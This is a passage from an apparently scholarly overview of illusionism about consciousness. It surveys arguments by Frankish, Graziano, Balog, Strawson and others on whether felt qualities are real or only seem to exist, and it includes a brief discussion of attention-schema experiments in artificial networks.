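Irvine and Sprevak raise a more basic objection of their own. Lara has to rely on memory to compare today with yesterday. But if she instead looks at a mountain scene with green grass, grey rock and blue sky, she seems to have several qualia at once. She can tell them apart, say which are more alike, and notice that there are many of them. None of this seems to require her to remember an earlier experience.

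Her knowledge is not empty in the way Dennett complained of, because something follows from it. For example, she knows that the grass and the sky look different to her, which she might not have known if she were colour-blind.

An eliminativist could reply that the patient knows only a pattern of differences. If the surgeon had swapped all her colour qualia in a way that kept the pattern, and had altered her memories to match, she would describe the scene exactly as before, so she can't know *which* qualia make up the pattern. That may be right, but the second step of the argument assumes that qualia make no difference that she can detect, and this is false if she can detect that one quale differs from another.

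The mountain scene doesn't prove that there are qualia, however. A simple computer program can also separate the green parts of a photograph from the blue parts, and few people think it has qualia. An eliminativist can say that Lara's brain does the same kind of sorting and that she mistakes the results for felt qualities. The example does show that if a person has trouble comparing colours over time, that is no reason to think she knows nothing about her present experience.

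### The beetle in the box

The second step starts from the claim that nobody can detect which quale an experience has. Irvine and Sprevak infer that qualia make no difference to anything else. Their supposed effects always come mixed with the effects of other things, chiefly memory. On this argument, we have no need to suppose that qualia exist, and should stop supposing it.

They support this with Wittgenstein's beetle in the box, which Mandik used to question whether "qualia" has a clear meaning. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines that each person has a box with something in it called a "beetle", which only its owner can see. He argues that if these people used the word among themselves, it would not name what was inside, because a box might even be empty. He says that we can "divide through" by the thing, as we cancel a number that appears on both sides of an equation.

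It isn't clear that Wittgenstein would have accepted the eliminativist conclusion. He says the object drops out *if* we think of the word for a sensation as a label attached to an object. He may have wanted us to give up that picture of how the word works, not sensations themselves. Dennett quotes his remark that a sensation is "not a something, but not a nothing either" and calls it hedging. According to *Philosophical Investigations 293*, Merrill and Jaakko Hintikka even argued that for Wittgenstein there really were private experiences, including pains.

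Whatever Wittgenstein thought, the inference is doubtful. If identical twins take turns running a shop and customers can never tell which twin is behind the counter, it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody is there. Similarly, even if Lara can't tell which quale she has, that needn't be a reason to think she has none.

The effects of one thing are also often mixed with the effects of another. If your bathroom scale shows a higher number this month, you may have gained weight or the spring may have worn out, but that is no reason to doubt that you have a weight. Irvine and Sprevak could answer that you can check the scale against another one, whereas Lara has no second way of measuring her qualia. But many things leave no evidence anyone could check. Either it rained on a particular hillside on a particular morning a million years ago or it didn't, although we will probably never find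 out.

The principle that we shouldn't believe in what makes no detectable difference is more reasonable as advice about theories. We shouldn't add something to a theory that explains the evidence equally well without it. Irvine and Sprevak have this milder version in mind when they call it "unmotivated" to suppose there are qualia independent of everything else, and say that insisting on them looks like dogma.

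The advice works best against dualists who think qualia have no effects on the brain. A conservative realist thinks that a quale *is* some process in the brain, and brain processes have effects. She may not know which process it is, and so may not know what happened to Lara, but she has independent reason to believe the process exists. Dualists will say they believe in qualia because they seem to be aware of them, not because they needed qualia to explain anything.

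Irvine and Sprevak accept that the way experience seems is a problem for their argument. Even to someone convinced by both steps, the sky will still seem to have a felt blue quality. A false belief in qualia doesn't appear to be enough to explain this, because people form that belief in response to how the sky seems.

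## If experience only seems to have felt qualities, what produces the seeming?

Some early eliminativists, probably including Feyerabend and Rorty, treated the belief in felt experience as a theoretical mistake. Illusionists think experience would still seem to have felt qualities whatever we believed about it, just as the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal when we know they are equal. Illusionists therefore have to explain what produces the seeming. Frankish calls this the illusion problem and thinks it should replace the hard problem.

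### Doing it the hard way

Frankish opens his 2016 case for illusionism with a remark by the magician James Randi about Uri Geller, who appeared to bend spoons with his mind. Randi said that if Geller was using divine powers, he was "doing it the hard way". Frankish thinks that giving experiences real felt qualities would be an equally hard way to make them seem to have some, so he rejects both radical and conservative realism.

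Frankish objects that radical realists revise our whole picture of nature because of what introspection seems to show. They also find it hard to explain how feelings affect what we do. People eat chocolate because of how it tastes, but if the taste is non-physical and physical causes fully account for every movement of the body, the taste makes no difference to what anyone eats. Some radical realists answer that felt qualities are the hidden inner nature of matter and so play a part in everything that happens. Frankish thinks this is an extravagant way to give them a role in our behavior.

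His positive argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When something resists physical explanation, or shows up from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion.
2. Felt qualities resist physical explanation and show up only in introspection.
3. We could be mistaken about them.
4. So we probably are.

The first step follows the way most people reason about ghosts. If a pale figure appears in a window, but only to someone standing at one spot on the pavement, it is probably a reflection. To support the third step, Frankish imagines a creature that has felt qualities but whose brain doesn't represent them. The creature could not notice, remember or describe them. So our own knowledge of our feelings must depend on representations, which can be false. We also can't check introspection by introspecting.

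The first step gives only some evidence of illusion. Many eighteenth-century scholars wrongly dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky. They changed their minds because anyone could examine the stones, whereas nobody can examine another person's felt qualities. The third step is more controversial, because some realists think we are aware of our feelings directly, with no representation in between. Frankish also argues that we could explain everything people say about consciousness without supposing that it exists. Chalmers had stated this argument in 1996 but did not accept it.

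### Can a physicalist keep the feel?

Frankish defends *strong illusionism*, the view that experiences have no felt qualities. *Weak illusionists* believe in something like diet qualia. They think felt qualities are real and physical, and that introspection misleads us only by making them seem private, indescribable or intrinsic. Many conservative realists hold this view, and Frankish says we might equally call it weak realism.

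Strong illusionists think that experiences have only *quasi-phenomenal properties*, Frankish's later name for zero qualia. Quasi-phenomenal redness is whatever physical property of an experience typically makes it seem to have a felt redness. It might be a messy combination of brain features, and nothing about it needs to be red or felt. Weak illusionists have to say that experiences have something more, because a property that only makes an experience seem to have a felt quality isn't itself a felt quality, just as a performer who only makes it look as if he bends spoons by thought doesn't have psychic powers.

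Frankish argued against diet qualia that physicalists can't say what they are beyond our judging that experience has a feel. He therefore expects conservative realists to become radical realists if they insist on a real feel that no physical theory captures, or illusionists if they explain only why we judge that there is one.

Many physicalists reply that feelings seem non-physical only because of the special way we think about them. A commuter may know a woman's face from the bus and her name from the newspaper without realising that they belong to the same person. Similarly, we think of pain in one way when we have it and in another when we study the brain, and we can't tell from either way of thinking that both are about the same thing. Philosophers call this reply the phenomenal concept strategy.

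Frankish thinks the strategy fails whichever way physicalists develop it. If thinking of pain from the inside only meant thinking "something is going on in me", nobody would be puzzled that pain is physical, since that something could easily be physical. But if it means thinking of pain as a *feel*, physicalists still have to explain the feel or admit that the concept misrepresents pain.

Balog defends the strategy, holding that our thoughts about our own experiences share their felt character. Through such a thought, a woman can have a rich grasp of her headache without learning anything about her neurons, so brain science will seem to leave something out even if the headache is entirely physical. Frankish objects that this explains at best why people suspect that feelings aren't physical, not how feelings could be physical. He adds that Balog believes a headache has its felt character even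 when nobody is thinking about it, so the puzzle can't be only about the thought.

Jesse Prinz's *Against Illusionism* (2016) defends the view that felt qualities are physical or functional states. According to Frankish, Prinz thinks that illusionists ask too much of physicalists, since scientists infer that one thing is identical with another from correlations and partial explanations rather than deducing it. Frankish replies that such identities usually go on to explain things. Once chemists knew that water was H2O, they could work out why it is liquid at room temperature, but nobody can work out from facts about neurons why a headache hurts. This is a fair complaint, but a physicalist can accept this gap without contradicting herself, so "collapse" seems too strong a word for what happens to her position.

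### Screens, colours and impossible triangles

Illusionists broadly agree about how the seeming arises. When someone tastes coffee, her brain goes into a complicated state that carries information about the drink and sets off reactions, memories and desires. Introspection leaves out most of this detail and presents the state as a single simple quality. Illusionists explain this simplification in different ways, often by analogy.

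Dennett compares introspection to a computer desktop. Users delete a file by dragging its icon onto a picture of a bin, although the computer contains no little files or bins. Likewise, introspection gives us a simplified picture of events in the brain, which helps us to manage ourselves but tells us little about how the brain works. Dennett admits that the comparison is imperfect, since the brain has no inner screen and no user watching it. On his view, the illusion consists in the judgements people make about their inner lives, and they make these judgements because each part of the brain has only limited access to the others. Balog objects that computer icons don't mislead anyone, because no user thinks that her files look like their icons. This seems right, but a child might think so, and Dennett could say that we all make the same kind of mistake about our own minds.

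Georges Rey thinks we project our own reactions onto the world. Because we react to a friend in much the same way from year to year, we come to believe in an unchanging self in the friend. Similarly, he thinks, we start with a modest idea of pain, linked to sensory information about where and how badly we are hurt, and to the way other people wince and cry out. We then come to believe in a single inner thing that we are aware of in our own case and that makes other people wince. Balog replies that when she attends to a pain she only notices it and projects nothing. Rey could answer that people don't notice themselves projecting. He also points out that we are just as sure that other people are conscious as that we are, which suggests that our idea of consciousness doesn't come from introspection alone.

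Derk Pereboom compares introspection to colour vision. A tomato's skin looks as if it has a quality resembling our sensation of red, but arguably it only reflects some kinds of light more than others. If so, vision misleads everyone about tomatoes all the time. Pereboom suggests that introspection may likewise mislead everyone about sensations, and that we find this harder to believe only because we can't check introspection with instruments or from another angle. He argues only that this is possible. The comparison is awkward in one respect, because people who deny that the tomato has this quality usually say that the quality is in the mind, and if Pereboom is right, it may not be there either.

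The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compares sensation to the Penrose triangle, a drawing of three bars joined in a way that no solid object could be. Richard Gregory built an object that looks just like the triangle from exactly the right angle. Humphrey thinks a sensation is brain activity that, in a similar way, would look unremarkable to a scientist but seems magical to the person who has it. He proposes that sensations evolved from animals' responses to stimuli, which moved inside the brain and now form feedback loops with incoming signals. When the brain monitors these loops, they seem to have otherworldly qualities. He thinks natural selection favoured this because creatures that find their sensations magical take more interest in being alive.

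Humphrey has since dropped the label "illusionist", which he calls "bad politics" because it invites people to ignore or ridicule the view. He also insists that sensations represent something real, namely how we evaluate what is happening to us. Frankish suspects that Humphrey is still an illusionist, because a sensation could represent a real evaluation through a fictional quality.

### A sketch of one's own attention

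The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has the most developed theory. In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) argues that people can say "There's an apple" only because their brains contain information about the apple, and that they can likewise say "I have an experience of the apple" only because their brains contain information that depicts them as having an experience. Having an experience wouldn't be enough to produce that information. The brain has a complicated pattern of blood flow, for example, but nobody can report it by introspection, because the brain doesn't turn it into information that people can think or talk about. If the experience were something over and above physical processes, neurons would need some way of detecting it, and scientists know of none.

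Graziano thinks the seeming comes from the brain's model of its own attention. *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb 2015) describes attention as a competition between signals for the brain's limited resources. It proposes that the brain controls this competition better if it has a simplified model of it, the *attention schema*, just as it uses a model of the body to control movement. The attention schema leaves out neurons and competing signals, and depicts attention only as the mind somehow taking hold of things. When people consult it, they conclude that they have a subjective awareness with no physical properties.

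This is why Graziano prefers to call consciousness a caricature rather than an illusion. He compares it to a picture of a house photocopied so often that it is hardly recognisable. The picture is inaccurate, but there is a real house. Frankish agrees that the brain's model is a caricature, but keeps the word "illusion" for the judgement that we are aware of private, intrinsic qualities. He calls phenomenal consciousness "a theoretical illusion built on an introspective caricature".

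Several kinds of evidence bear on the theory:

- People can attend to something without being aware of it. Graziano and Webb say that we should expect this, since any model sometimes fails to match what it represents.
- According to *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review of the field, Graziano and Sabine Kastner argued that the same machinery tracks other people's awareness and our own. They cited out-of-body experiences and neglect, a condition in which brain damage makes patients ignore one side of space.
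- *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* describes work from Graziano's laboratory in which people who saw someone gazing at an unstable object seemed to infer that the gaze was exerting a force on it. This fits the idea that people picture awareness as something that flows out of the eyes.

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether a model of attention is useful. They trained artificial networks to tell pictures apart, and some also learned to predict their own attention, meaning which parts of a picture they weighted most. Networks then had to tell genuine records of another network's attention from scrambled ones. Those that had learned to predict their own attention were better at this, and other networks recognised their attention more easily. Pairs of such networks also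 did better at painting a scene together, a task that required them to predict each other. The gains appeared only in tasks about attention, and extra complexity didn't explain them.

These results support the claim that modeling attention is useful. They don't show that people say they are conscious *because* they have such a model, since none of the networks had to describe an experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI for consciousness, considers what the theory implies for a system that can produce such descriptions. If the system had a model of its own attention, it might report feeling as if it had a mind focusing on the user's words. On Graziano's theory, it would be describing its model, just as people do. But a system trained on human writing could produce the same sentence by imitation, so researchers would have to show that altering the model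 of attention altered the report.

The theory also seems better suited to explaining why people think they are aware of things than why red seems so different from the taste of salt. If the schema depicts a single relation, the mind taking hold of something, then the differences have to come from the sensory information itself.

### An illusion that seems impossible

François Kammerer argues in *Can you believe it?* that even the best illusionist theories, among which he counts Pereboom's and Graziano's, fail to explain why illusionism is so hard to accept. Most people who measure the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion readily accept that they are equal, but hardly anyone can accept that their experience only seems to have felt qualities. Kammerer calls the problem of explaining this resistance the illusion meta-problem, and Chalmers calls it the resistance problem.

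Our certainty that we are conscious is only part of what makes it hard to accept that experience is an illusion. In *The illusion of conscious experience*, Kammerer observes that he is also very sure he has two hands, yet he can easily imagine that he is hallucinating them. He can't clearly imagine seeming to have an experience of red without having one. We can make sense of some mistakes about experience. A blindfolded student, told that someone is about to cut his throat with a razor, feels something touch his neck and judges that he is in pain, then realises that it was only an icicle. We can understand this as a hasty judgement, but it is much harder to suppose that everything seemed to him exactly as if he were in pain, although he never was.

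Kammerer blames an innate, unconscious theory of mind, which has roughly these principles:

1. Things can appear to people, correctly or incorrectly.
2. They appear because people are affected in some way inside, and these inner effects are experiences.
3. What appears is whatever the inner effect most resembles.

Suppose Julie sees a red rose. On this theory, she is in the inner state that, of all her possible states, most resembles the presence of a red rose. She could be in the same state with no rose present, which is how the theory explains hallucination. Suppose instead it appears to Julie that she is having an *experience* of a red rose. Then she must be in the state that most resembles that experience. But nothing resembles an experience as closely as the experience itself, so she must be having it. The theory therefore rules out an illusion of experience.

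Kammerer thinks this theory is false, because no inner state makes things appear by resembling them. Illusionists can avoid the contradiction by using "seems" in a technical sense, to mean a brief disposition to believe something, where the disposition persists whatever else we learn. In that sense, it can seem to Julie that she has an experience when she has none, which is still hard to believe but no longer contradictory.

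Kammerer acknowledges that he offers no experimental evidence. He points out that philosophers since Aristotle have said that experiences resemble what they present, and that people's untaught ideas about physics are often wrong too. The robot studies, in which ordinary people did not class seeing red with feeling pain, give some reason to doubt that everyone has a single innate concept of experience. Even if he is right about the theory of mind, that doesn't favour illusionism over realism, because illusionism would seem absurd if our minds worked as he says, but also if it were false and we could tell.

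### What would test these accounts

Illusionists sometimes argue that people are often badly wrong about their own experience. In one kind of experiment, a picture flickers on and off while part of it changes colour, and people fail to notice at first. Dennett asks whether their felt colours change before they notice. If they do, people can be wrong about their own qualia. If they don't, qualia look like products of judgement. If nobody knows, it is unclear what could settle the question.

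This is a good argument against claims to infallibility, but experimenters may have overstated how much people miss. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) reports five experiments, with more than 25,000 participants, on objects that people miss while attending to something else. Groups of people who all said they had noticed nothing could still report features of the object. People seem to be cautious about saying they saw something, so a "no" is weaker evidence of a gap in experience than researchers had assumed. In any case, these experiments are about how much people experience, and someone who misses half the scene could still have felt qualities in the other half.

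Split-brain patients allow a more specific test of illusionism, because each half of the brain shows everyday signs of being conscious. If consciousness is an illusion of introspection, each half must be able to introspect. Nicole Marinsek and Michael Gazzaniga reviewed the evidence and tentatively concluded that each half can.

The theories themselves suggest other tests:

| Theory | What would support it | What would count against it |
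|---|---|---|
| Dennett's desktop | Where people's descriptions of their inner lives are inaccurate, the simplification helps them control themselves | The inaccuracies serve no purpose |
| Rey's projection | People credit robots with feelings when the robots behave like us, even if they know how the robots work | Behaviour makes little difference |
| Humphrey's feedback loops | Interrupting the loops makes sensations seem flat, while people still perceive normally | Interrupting them changes nothing |
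| Graziano's attention schema | When people attend to something without being aware of it, they control their attention less well | They control it equally well |
| Kammerer's theory of mind | People everywhere find "I only seem to be in pain" contradictory | Many people find it easy to understand |

Pereboom's hypothesis is missing from the table because it specifies no mechanism. The other hypotheses might pass their tests without showing that felt qualities are unreal. A realist can accept that the brain has an attention schema, for example, and say that the schema depicts real experience.

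Training introspection might provide another test. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) proposes choosing a mental process that people can't report accurately, teaching them to attend to it, and checking their reports against objective evidence. Frankish hopes that as people learn more about their brains, they may come to see their inner lives as complex processes, much as someone who learns how a trick works stops seeing a miracle. If trained observers stopped describing simple felt qualities, illusionists would have some support. But if they didn't, illusionists could say that the illusion is innate, so we would learn little.

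### Is the trick easier than the miracle?

Prinz suspects that the illusion problem is no easier than the hard problem and that solving it takes much the same resources. One reason is that experience has more detail than belief, since a person can see far more shades than she has concepts for. If her illusion consists only of beliefs, it can't be as rich as experience seems, and if it consists of felt states, the illusionist hasn't eliminated anything.

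Frankish replies that there are other options. Brains can represent fine detail without any feeling, and an illusion could use that detail. Someone might represent her experience as having *this* quality, where "this" depends on precise but unfelt information about a shade of color. He also appeals to stage magic, where the more miraculous an effect seems, the easier it is to fake than to produce. Appearing to saw someone in half and restore her, for example, is much easier than doing it.

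The comparison with magic doesn't settle the matter, because a magician needs an audience that can already see, and we are asking how watching comes to feel like anything. But realists and illusionists must both explain how the brain represents subtle differences between shades and why people describe their experiences as they do. An illusionist who explained all this would be finished, while a realist would still have to explain the feeling. Prinz could reply that if the feeling is itself one of those brain processes, there is nothing more to explain.

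### Where would the false feelings get their content?

Balog's more specific objection concerns where the idea of how pain feels could have come from if nothing has ever felt like anything. People can think about unicorns, which don't exist, because they have seen horses and horns and can combine the two ideas. But the idea of how pain feels doesn't seem to consist of simpler ideas. Balog says that illusionists must either treat it as a miracle that our thoughts can be about felt qualities that don't exist or accept that the thoughts are meaningless "mental junk". She thinks illusionism seems intelligible only because we do know what feelings are.

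One of Frankish's answers is that our idea of felt qualities may get its content from its role in the mind, including its links to other ideas, to sensory information and to our reactions. He also suggests that the idea is less simple than it seems. People with a condition called pain asymbolia recognise their pains but don't find them distressing, so distress may be a separable part of our ordinary idea of pain.

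His best suggestion is that the idea has two parts. One is a general theory that the mind has simple, private qualities. The other is an ability to recognise a particular brain state when it occurs, without knowing what it is. He compares this to someone at a séance who points at a wisp of something and says "that kind of ectoplasm". There is no ectoplasm, but the person has a meaningful thought and can recognise the stuff again.

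This answers much of the objection, because it explains how a thought can be both specific and false. But Balog can reply that the believer in ectoplasm at least *sees* a wisp, whereas on the illusionist's account nothing has the look of a wisp. Shabasson, in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness* (2021), instead proposes that introspection leads us to make mistaken unconscious inferences about our sensory states.

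Balog also accuses Frankish of inconsistency. Frankish says that if we knew everything about how the brain represents its own states, we could not clearly imagine a creature that had those representations but lacked an inner life like ours. Balog objects that zombies would then be inconceivable, and Frankish would lose a major reason for thinking that felt qualities can't be physical. Frankish answers that he was predicting a change in our idea of an inner life. If we came to think of it as a set of representations, we could no longer imagine a creature that had them all but lacked an inner life. This wouldn't show that felt qualities are real, just as understanding a magic trick doesn't show that magic is real. The reply is consistent, but it depends on a change that hasn't happened yet. In *The Abolition of Phenomena* (2023), Balog still argues that we can reject strong illusionism without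 waiting for experiments.

### Illusionism without physicalism

In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, James Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that felt qualities are an illusion if physicalism is true. He used to be a physicalist illusionist, but he now rejects physicalism while remaining an illusionist.

He gives two reasons. Physicalist illusionists say that when he closes his eyes and seems to see a vivid red patch, he is only inclined to judge that there is one, and that nothing like a red patch exists in his brain or anywhere else. He would then have no evidence for his judgement, and he compares the urge to make it to Tourette's syndrome. His second reason is that people built their physical picture of the world from their experiences. If Egyptologists discovered that a book they had relied on for a thousand years was completely unreliable, they would have to doubt much of what they believed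 about Egypt. He thinks physicalists who call experience an illusion should doubt physicalism in the same way.

Frankish replies that only the felt aspect of experience is an illusion. Someone may be right that she is seeing a red postbox but wrong that her experience has a reddish feel. Evolution gave us senses that track postboxes and other things well enough, and scientists can work out which of our impressions to trust. Misleading representations can also be useful. For example, the quickest way to pick out objects like Gregory's is to notice that they look like impossible triangles.

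This seems a good answer to the second reason. As for the first, people often make reliable judgements without evidence they could cite, for instance about which way up they are in the dark. But illusionists hold that the judgement about the red patch is false, so they still have to explain why it comes so naturally.

Tartaglia's alternative starts with dreams. If you dream that you are studying your own brain, your experiences depend on a brain outside the dream, not on the one you are studying. He suggests that waking experience is similar, in that what we misrepresent as felt qualities is real but lies outside the whole world of space and time that scientists describe. By his own account, we can say only that it exists and lies beyond that world. His view therefore doesn't conflict with science, but, as Frankish says, it also doesn't help us understand consciousness.

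### Quasi-lions

In 2026 Frankish argued with Walter Veit, a philosopher who accepts much of Frankish's view. Veit had written a book arguing that consciousness evolved to help animals make difficult trade-offs, and the journal *Adaptive Behavior* published nine responses with his replies. Veit writes in *What is consciousness?* that Frankish worried that phrases in the book such as "imperative feelings" brought back the idea of private qualities that no science could explain, and urged him to drop words like "qualia".

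Veit agrees that introspection distorts, and he has sometimes called himself an illusionist. But he thinks scientists should correct the meaning of words like "consciousness", not abandon them. Biologists once thought that living things had a vital spark and that each species had an unchanging essence. When they gave up these beliefs, they didn't start talking about "quasi-life" or "quasi-lions". He adds that changing the vocabulary hasn't helped illusionists, whom critics still accuse of explaining consciousness away.

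Frankish had considered something like Veit's proposal in 2016. He noted that when scientists decided that colours depend on the mind, they redefined colours as whatever causes our colour sensations, rather than saying that tomatoes have no colour. We could similarly redefine felt qualities as quasi-phenomenal ones, but he thought this would cause confusion, because the old meaning is so closely tied to dualism.

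Frankish expects people to go on talking about feelings in the old sense in everyday life. Someone who says that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking isn't talking about the actor's gestures, and she isn't making a mistake, even though nobody on stage was in anguish. Frankish thinks we can talk about how things feel in the same way, as part of a fiction that matters to us.

The two philosophers may each be right about a different word. "Feeling", like "life", is an ordinary word that people used long before anyone had a theory of what it named, so it can survive a change of theory. "Qualia" is a technical term, and Frankish says that philosophers coined it to mark a contrast with anything functional. If scientists discovered that qualia were functional, they could still use the word, but they would have to keep explaining that it no longer marked that contrast.

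## Is one's own consciousness beyond doubt?

Veit and Frankish disagree about which words to keep, but many philosophers think illusionism fails before that question comes up. They say that anyone who has had a headache knows that felt experience exists. If they are right, felt experience can't be an illusion, however well illusionists explain how such an illusion could arise.

### If it seems to hurt, it hurts

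Most things can seem different from how they are. When the train beside ours pulls out, for example, our own train seems to move. In *The Consciousness Deniers*, a 2018 essay in the New York Review of Books, Strawson argued that experience is an exception. If a hypnotist makes you feel intense pain, you are in pain even though your body is unharmed, because seeming to feel pain is the same as feeling it. Strawson concludes that anyone who says we only seem to have experiences has already admitted that we have them. In *A hundred years of consciousness* (2019), he adds that if a hypnotist has convinced a man that someone shot him in the stomach, and the man is doubled up on the ground as a result, we have a moral reason to end the hypnosis.

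Searle had made the same argument in 1995, in an exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books. He asked readers to pinch their left forearms and notice the pain. He accepts that we can be wrong about some aspects of a pain. For instance, it seems to be in the arm, but he thinks neurobiologists have shown that it isn't literally there. He thinks we can't be wrong that there is a pain, though, because "the existence of the appearance is the reality in question".

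The idea that one's own consciousness is beyond doubt goes back to Descartes, who found that he could doubt whether there was a world outside him, and even whether he had a body, but not that thoughts and experiences were occurring in his mind. Frankish (2025) rejects the idea but explains its appeal in *Consciousness is not what it seems*. If we suspect that the lighting is odd, we stop saying that a dress is yellow and say only that it seems yellow. Someone could then convince us that the dress isn't yellow, but not that it doesn't seem yellow to us.

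Balog also draws on Descartes, who argued that he could not doubt that he was thinking, since doubting is a kind of thinking. When she reflects on her thought that new intelligent species might come into being, she can't be wrong about which thought it is, because her reflection contains the thought. She believes her attention to her anger contains the anger in the same way. An illusionist would have to say "I am aware of what appears to be this feeling, but the feeling doesn't exist", which she thinks anyone can see is false.

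We can put the objection like this:

1. It seems to us that we have felt experiences.
2. Whenever something seems some way to us, we have a felt experience.
3. So we have felt experiences.

### Does the denial refute itself?

Some critics go further and say that nobody could deny felt experience without having some. The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup made this charge against Graziano in *The Mysterious Disappearance of Consciousness* (IAI News, 2020). Graziano had written that consciousness "doesn't happen" and is "a mistaken construct". Kastrup wondered what conscious inner dialogue could persuade someone that he had none.

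In *Why you don't know your own mind*, Graziano replied that he had never denied that people have an inner dialogue. He argued instead that the brain's model of itself is simplified, like its model of a chair, so the consciousness we have must differ from the consciousness we think we have.

In IAI News' *The Mysterious Reappearance of Consciousness*, Kastrup replied that Graziano can't say that consciousness doesn't happen and also that he never denied it. He accused illusionists of using "consciousness" to mean felt experience when they claim to have got rid of the hard problem, and something else when critics object that everyone has felt experience. Strawson calls this "looking-glassing" a word, which means using it in a way that excludes its actual meaning.

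Kastrup is right to object to Graziano's wording, since someone who thinks the brain draws a caricature of something real should not say that the thing doesn't happen. But using a word inconsistently does not make a view self-refuting. A claim refutes itself when making it requires what it denies, as when someone says aloud, "I can't speak." Denying that there are felt qualities requires thoughts, beliefs and perhaps inner speech, all of which illusionists accept. The denial refutes itself only if thinking also requires felt qualities, which is part of the dispute.

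Searle, too, calls Dennett's view self-refuting, but his reason is that it denies the data a theory of consciousness is supposed to explain. That would make it a bad theory, though not a contradictory one. Illusionists answer that the data are people's experiences, and that it is an open question whether these have felt qualities. Frankish, also replying to Kastrup in IAI News' *The demystification of consciousness*, repeats that he rejects only one account of what experiences are. He thinks many people find that account so natural that rejecting it sounds to them like denying consciousness altogether.

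### Two meanings of "seems"

The word "seems" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the feeling sense, it describes an experience, as when the sky seems blue to someone looking at it. In the judging sense, it reports what someone is inclined to judge. A person who has read the notice on the door might say that the bank seems to be closed on Mondays, though this doesn't feel like anything in particular.

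If "seems" has the feeling sense, the objection works, because a pain that seems to hurt is then an experience with a painful feel. But in that sense the first step of the argument, that it seems to us that we have felt experiences, already says that we have them, and an illusionist won't accept it. In the judging sense, she will accept the first step, since she agrees that we are strongly inclined to judge that our experiences have felt qualities. She will then deny the second step, because people can be inclined to judge things that are false.

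Illusionists mean the judging sense, but they include more than a passing opinion. Frankish gives the example of an after-image. If you stare at a deep purple-blue patch for a minute and then look at a white wall, the wall seems yellow. You know it is white, but your visual system still reacts much as it would to a yellow wall and sets off the same associations and emotional responses. Frankish thinks this pattern of reactions is what it is for the wall to seem yellow. He takes the illusion of felt qualities to be another such pattern, consisting of the reactions that direct awareness of those qualities would produce in us, including a firm belief that we are aware of them. He asks readers to imagine all of these effects without the qualities themselves.

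On this account, the hypnotised man is in pain. He groans, his heart races, and he desperately wants it to stop. Frankish can therefore agree with Strawson that we should end the hypnosis. He can even agree that seeming to be in pain is being in pain, as long as "pain" means the whole reaction. He denies only that the pain has a felt quality. So the example shows that someone can be in pain without an injury, but not that illusionists are wrong about what pain is.

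The distinction also bears on one of Strawson's accusations against Dennett. In 1991 Dennett allowed that it really seems to us that we have qualia, but in 2007 he wrote that "there are no real seemings". He compared our judgements about qualia to novels, which are about their characters even though the characters don't exist. Strawson thinks Dennett changed his position because the earlier one had failed. But the two remarks are consistent if Dennett meant that we really are inclined to judge that we have qualia, with no further felt seeming behind the judgement.

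Realists find this hard to accept. In a discussion with Frankish in *Phenomenal Consciousness*, the realist Tom Clark argues that people described their experiences as having qualities long before anyone had a theory of them, which would be strange if nothing like a quality had ever appeared to them. He adds that in dreams and after-images there is no coloured object, so the colour must belong to the experience. Frankish compares the colour to the movement in certain pictures of spirals, which seem to turn although nothing is turning on the page or in the head.

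The spiral is a good answer to the claim that the colour must be somewhere, since the brain can represent movement without anything moving. It doesn't answer Clark's other point, because he could say that the spiral does *look* as if it is turning, and that he wants this look explained. Frankish would reply that the look is also a pattern of reactions. Each side is then interpreting the other's examples in its own sense of "seems".

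### Can anyone settle this without assuming the answer?

Strawson admits that he begs the question, meaning that he assumes what he is supposed to prove. He thinks this is sometimes the right thing to do. To show why, he imagines a theory that consciousness is just pizza. Strictly speaking, the pizza theory doesn't deny that consciousness exists, since pizza exists. We reject it because we know what consciousness is like and know that it isn't pizza. Strawson thinks we can reject the theory that consciousness is just behaviour, or a disposition to behave in certain ways, on the same grounds. In his 2019 paper he agrees with Rey that realists must beg the question to defend their position against someone who denies experience.

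The comparison with pizza is less helpful than it looks. We can reject the pizza theory without looking inside ourselves, because people who have never eaten pizza are awake, see things and complain of headaches. Evidence of this kind doesn't rule out the theory that consciousness is a pattern of reactions. Strawson replies that this misses the point, because both theories leave out what experience is like. His reply assumes that experience has something that they leave out, which the illusionist denies.

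Illusionists also beg the question if they insist that "seems" can only mean a disposition to judge, because that definition rules out felt experience.

One could begin instead with a description that both sides accept. Frankish proposes that "conscious experience" should name whatever we have when we see, taste or hurt, while leaving open whether it has felt qualities or only produces the illusion of them. A realist loses nothing by accepting this description, because she can still argue that experience has felt qualities, though she will complain that it treats the most certain thing she knows as an open question.

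Her best argument might be that sincere reports of how things seem are hard to challenge. Descartes's explanation is that we are directly aware of something in the mind that can't be other than it seems. Frankish offers a rival explanation, using the example of a fire alarm that goes off by playing a recording of someone shouting, "The fire alarm is going off!" The announcement can't be false, because playing it *is* the alarm's going off. Similarly, he thinks that being disposed to think and say that a dress seems yellow is a central part of the pattern of reactions that makes it seem yellow. So when we sincerely say it, we are displaying the pattern as well as describing it.

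If this explanation works, the authority of these reports can't decide between the two sides, because we would expect it whichever side is right. But the explanation doesn't obviously cover everything Descartes found certain. It explains why a person can't be wrong that she is reacting in a certain way, whereas most people would say they are certain of what it feels like.

Balog tries to argue against illusionism without relying on neutral ground. Illusionists usually describe introspection from the outside, as one part of the brain representing another, and their view doesn't sound contradictory when described this way. Balog replies that "Water is not H2O" doesn't sound contradictory either, but it makes the same claim as "Water is not water". She thinks illusionism is likewise obviously false once we restate it from the inside. The argument is clever, but it relies on her claim that awareness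 of a feeling contains the feeling, which illusionists think is one more thing that introspection gets wrong. Balog fairly answers that they must then explain why it seems so, and that we could hardly reason at all if we also doubted what we were thinking at a given moment.

Frankish suggests that the test is whether research based on illusionism succeeds. If researchers explain in detail why we are so sure that we have felt qualities, without mentioning those qualities, our certainty may weaken. He admits that illusionists have only vague sketches so far. Success would also be less decisive than he hopes, because a physicalist who thinks that felt qualities are brain processes could say that the explanation had mentioned them all along under another name. In the same way, a full explanation of why we believe in trees would mention trees, but it might call them "arrangements of cells".

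### The remark about jazz

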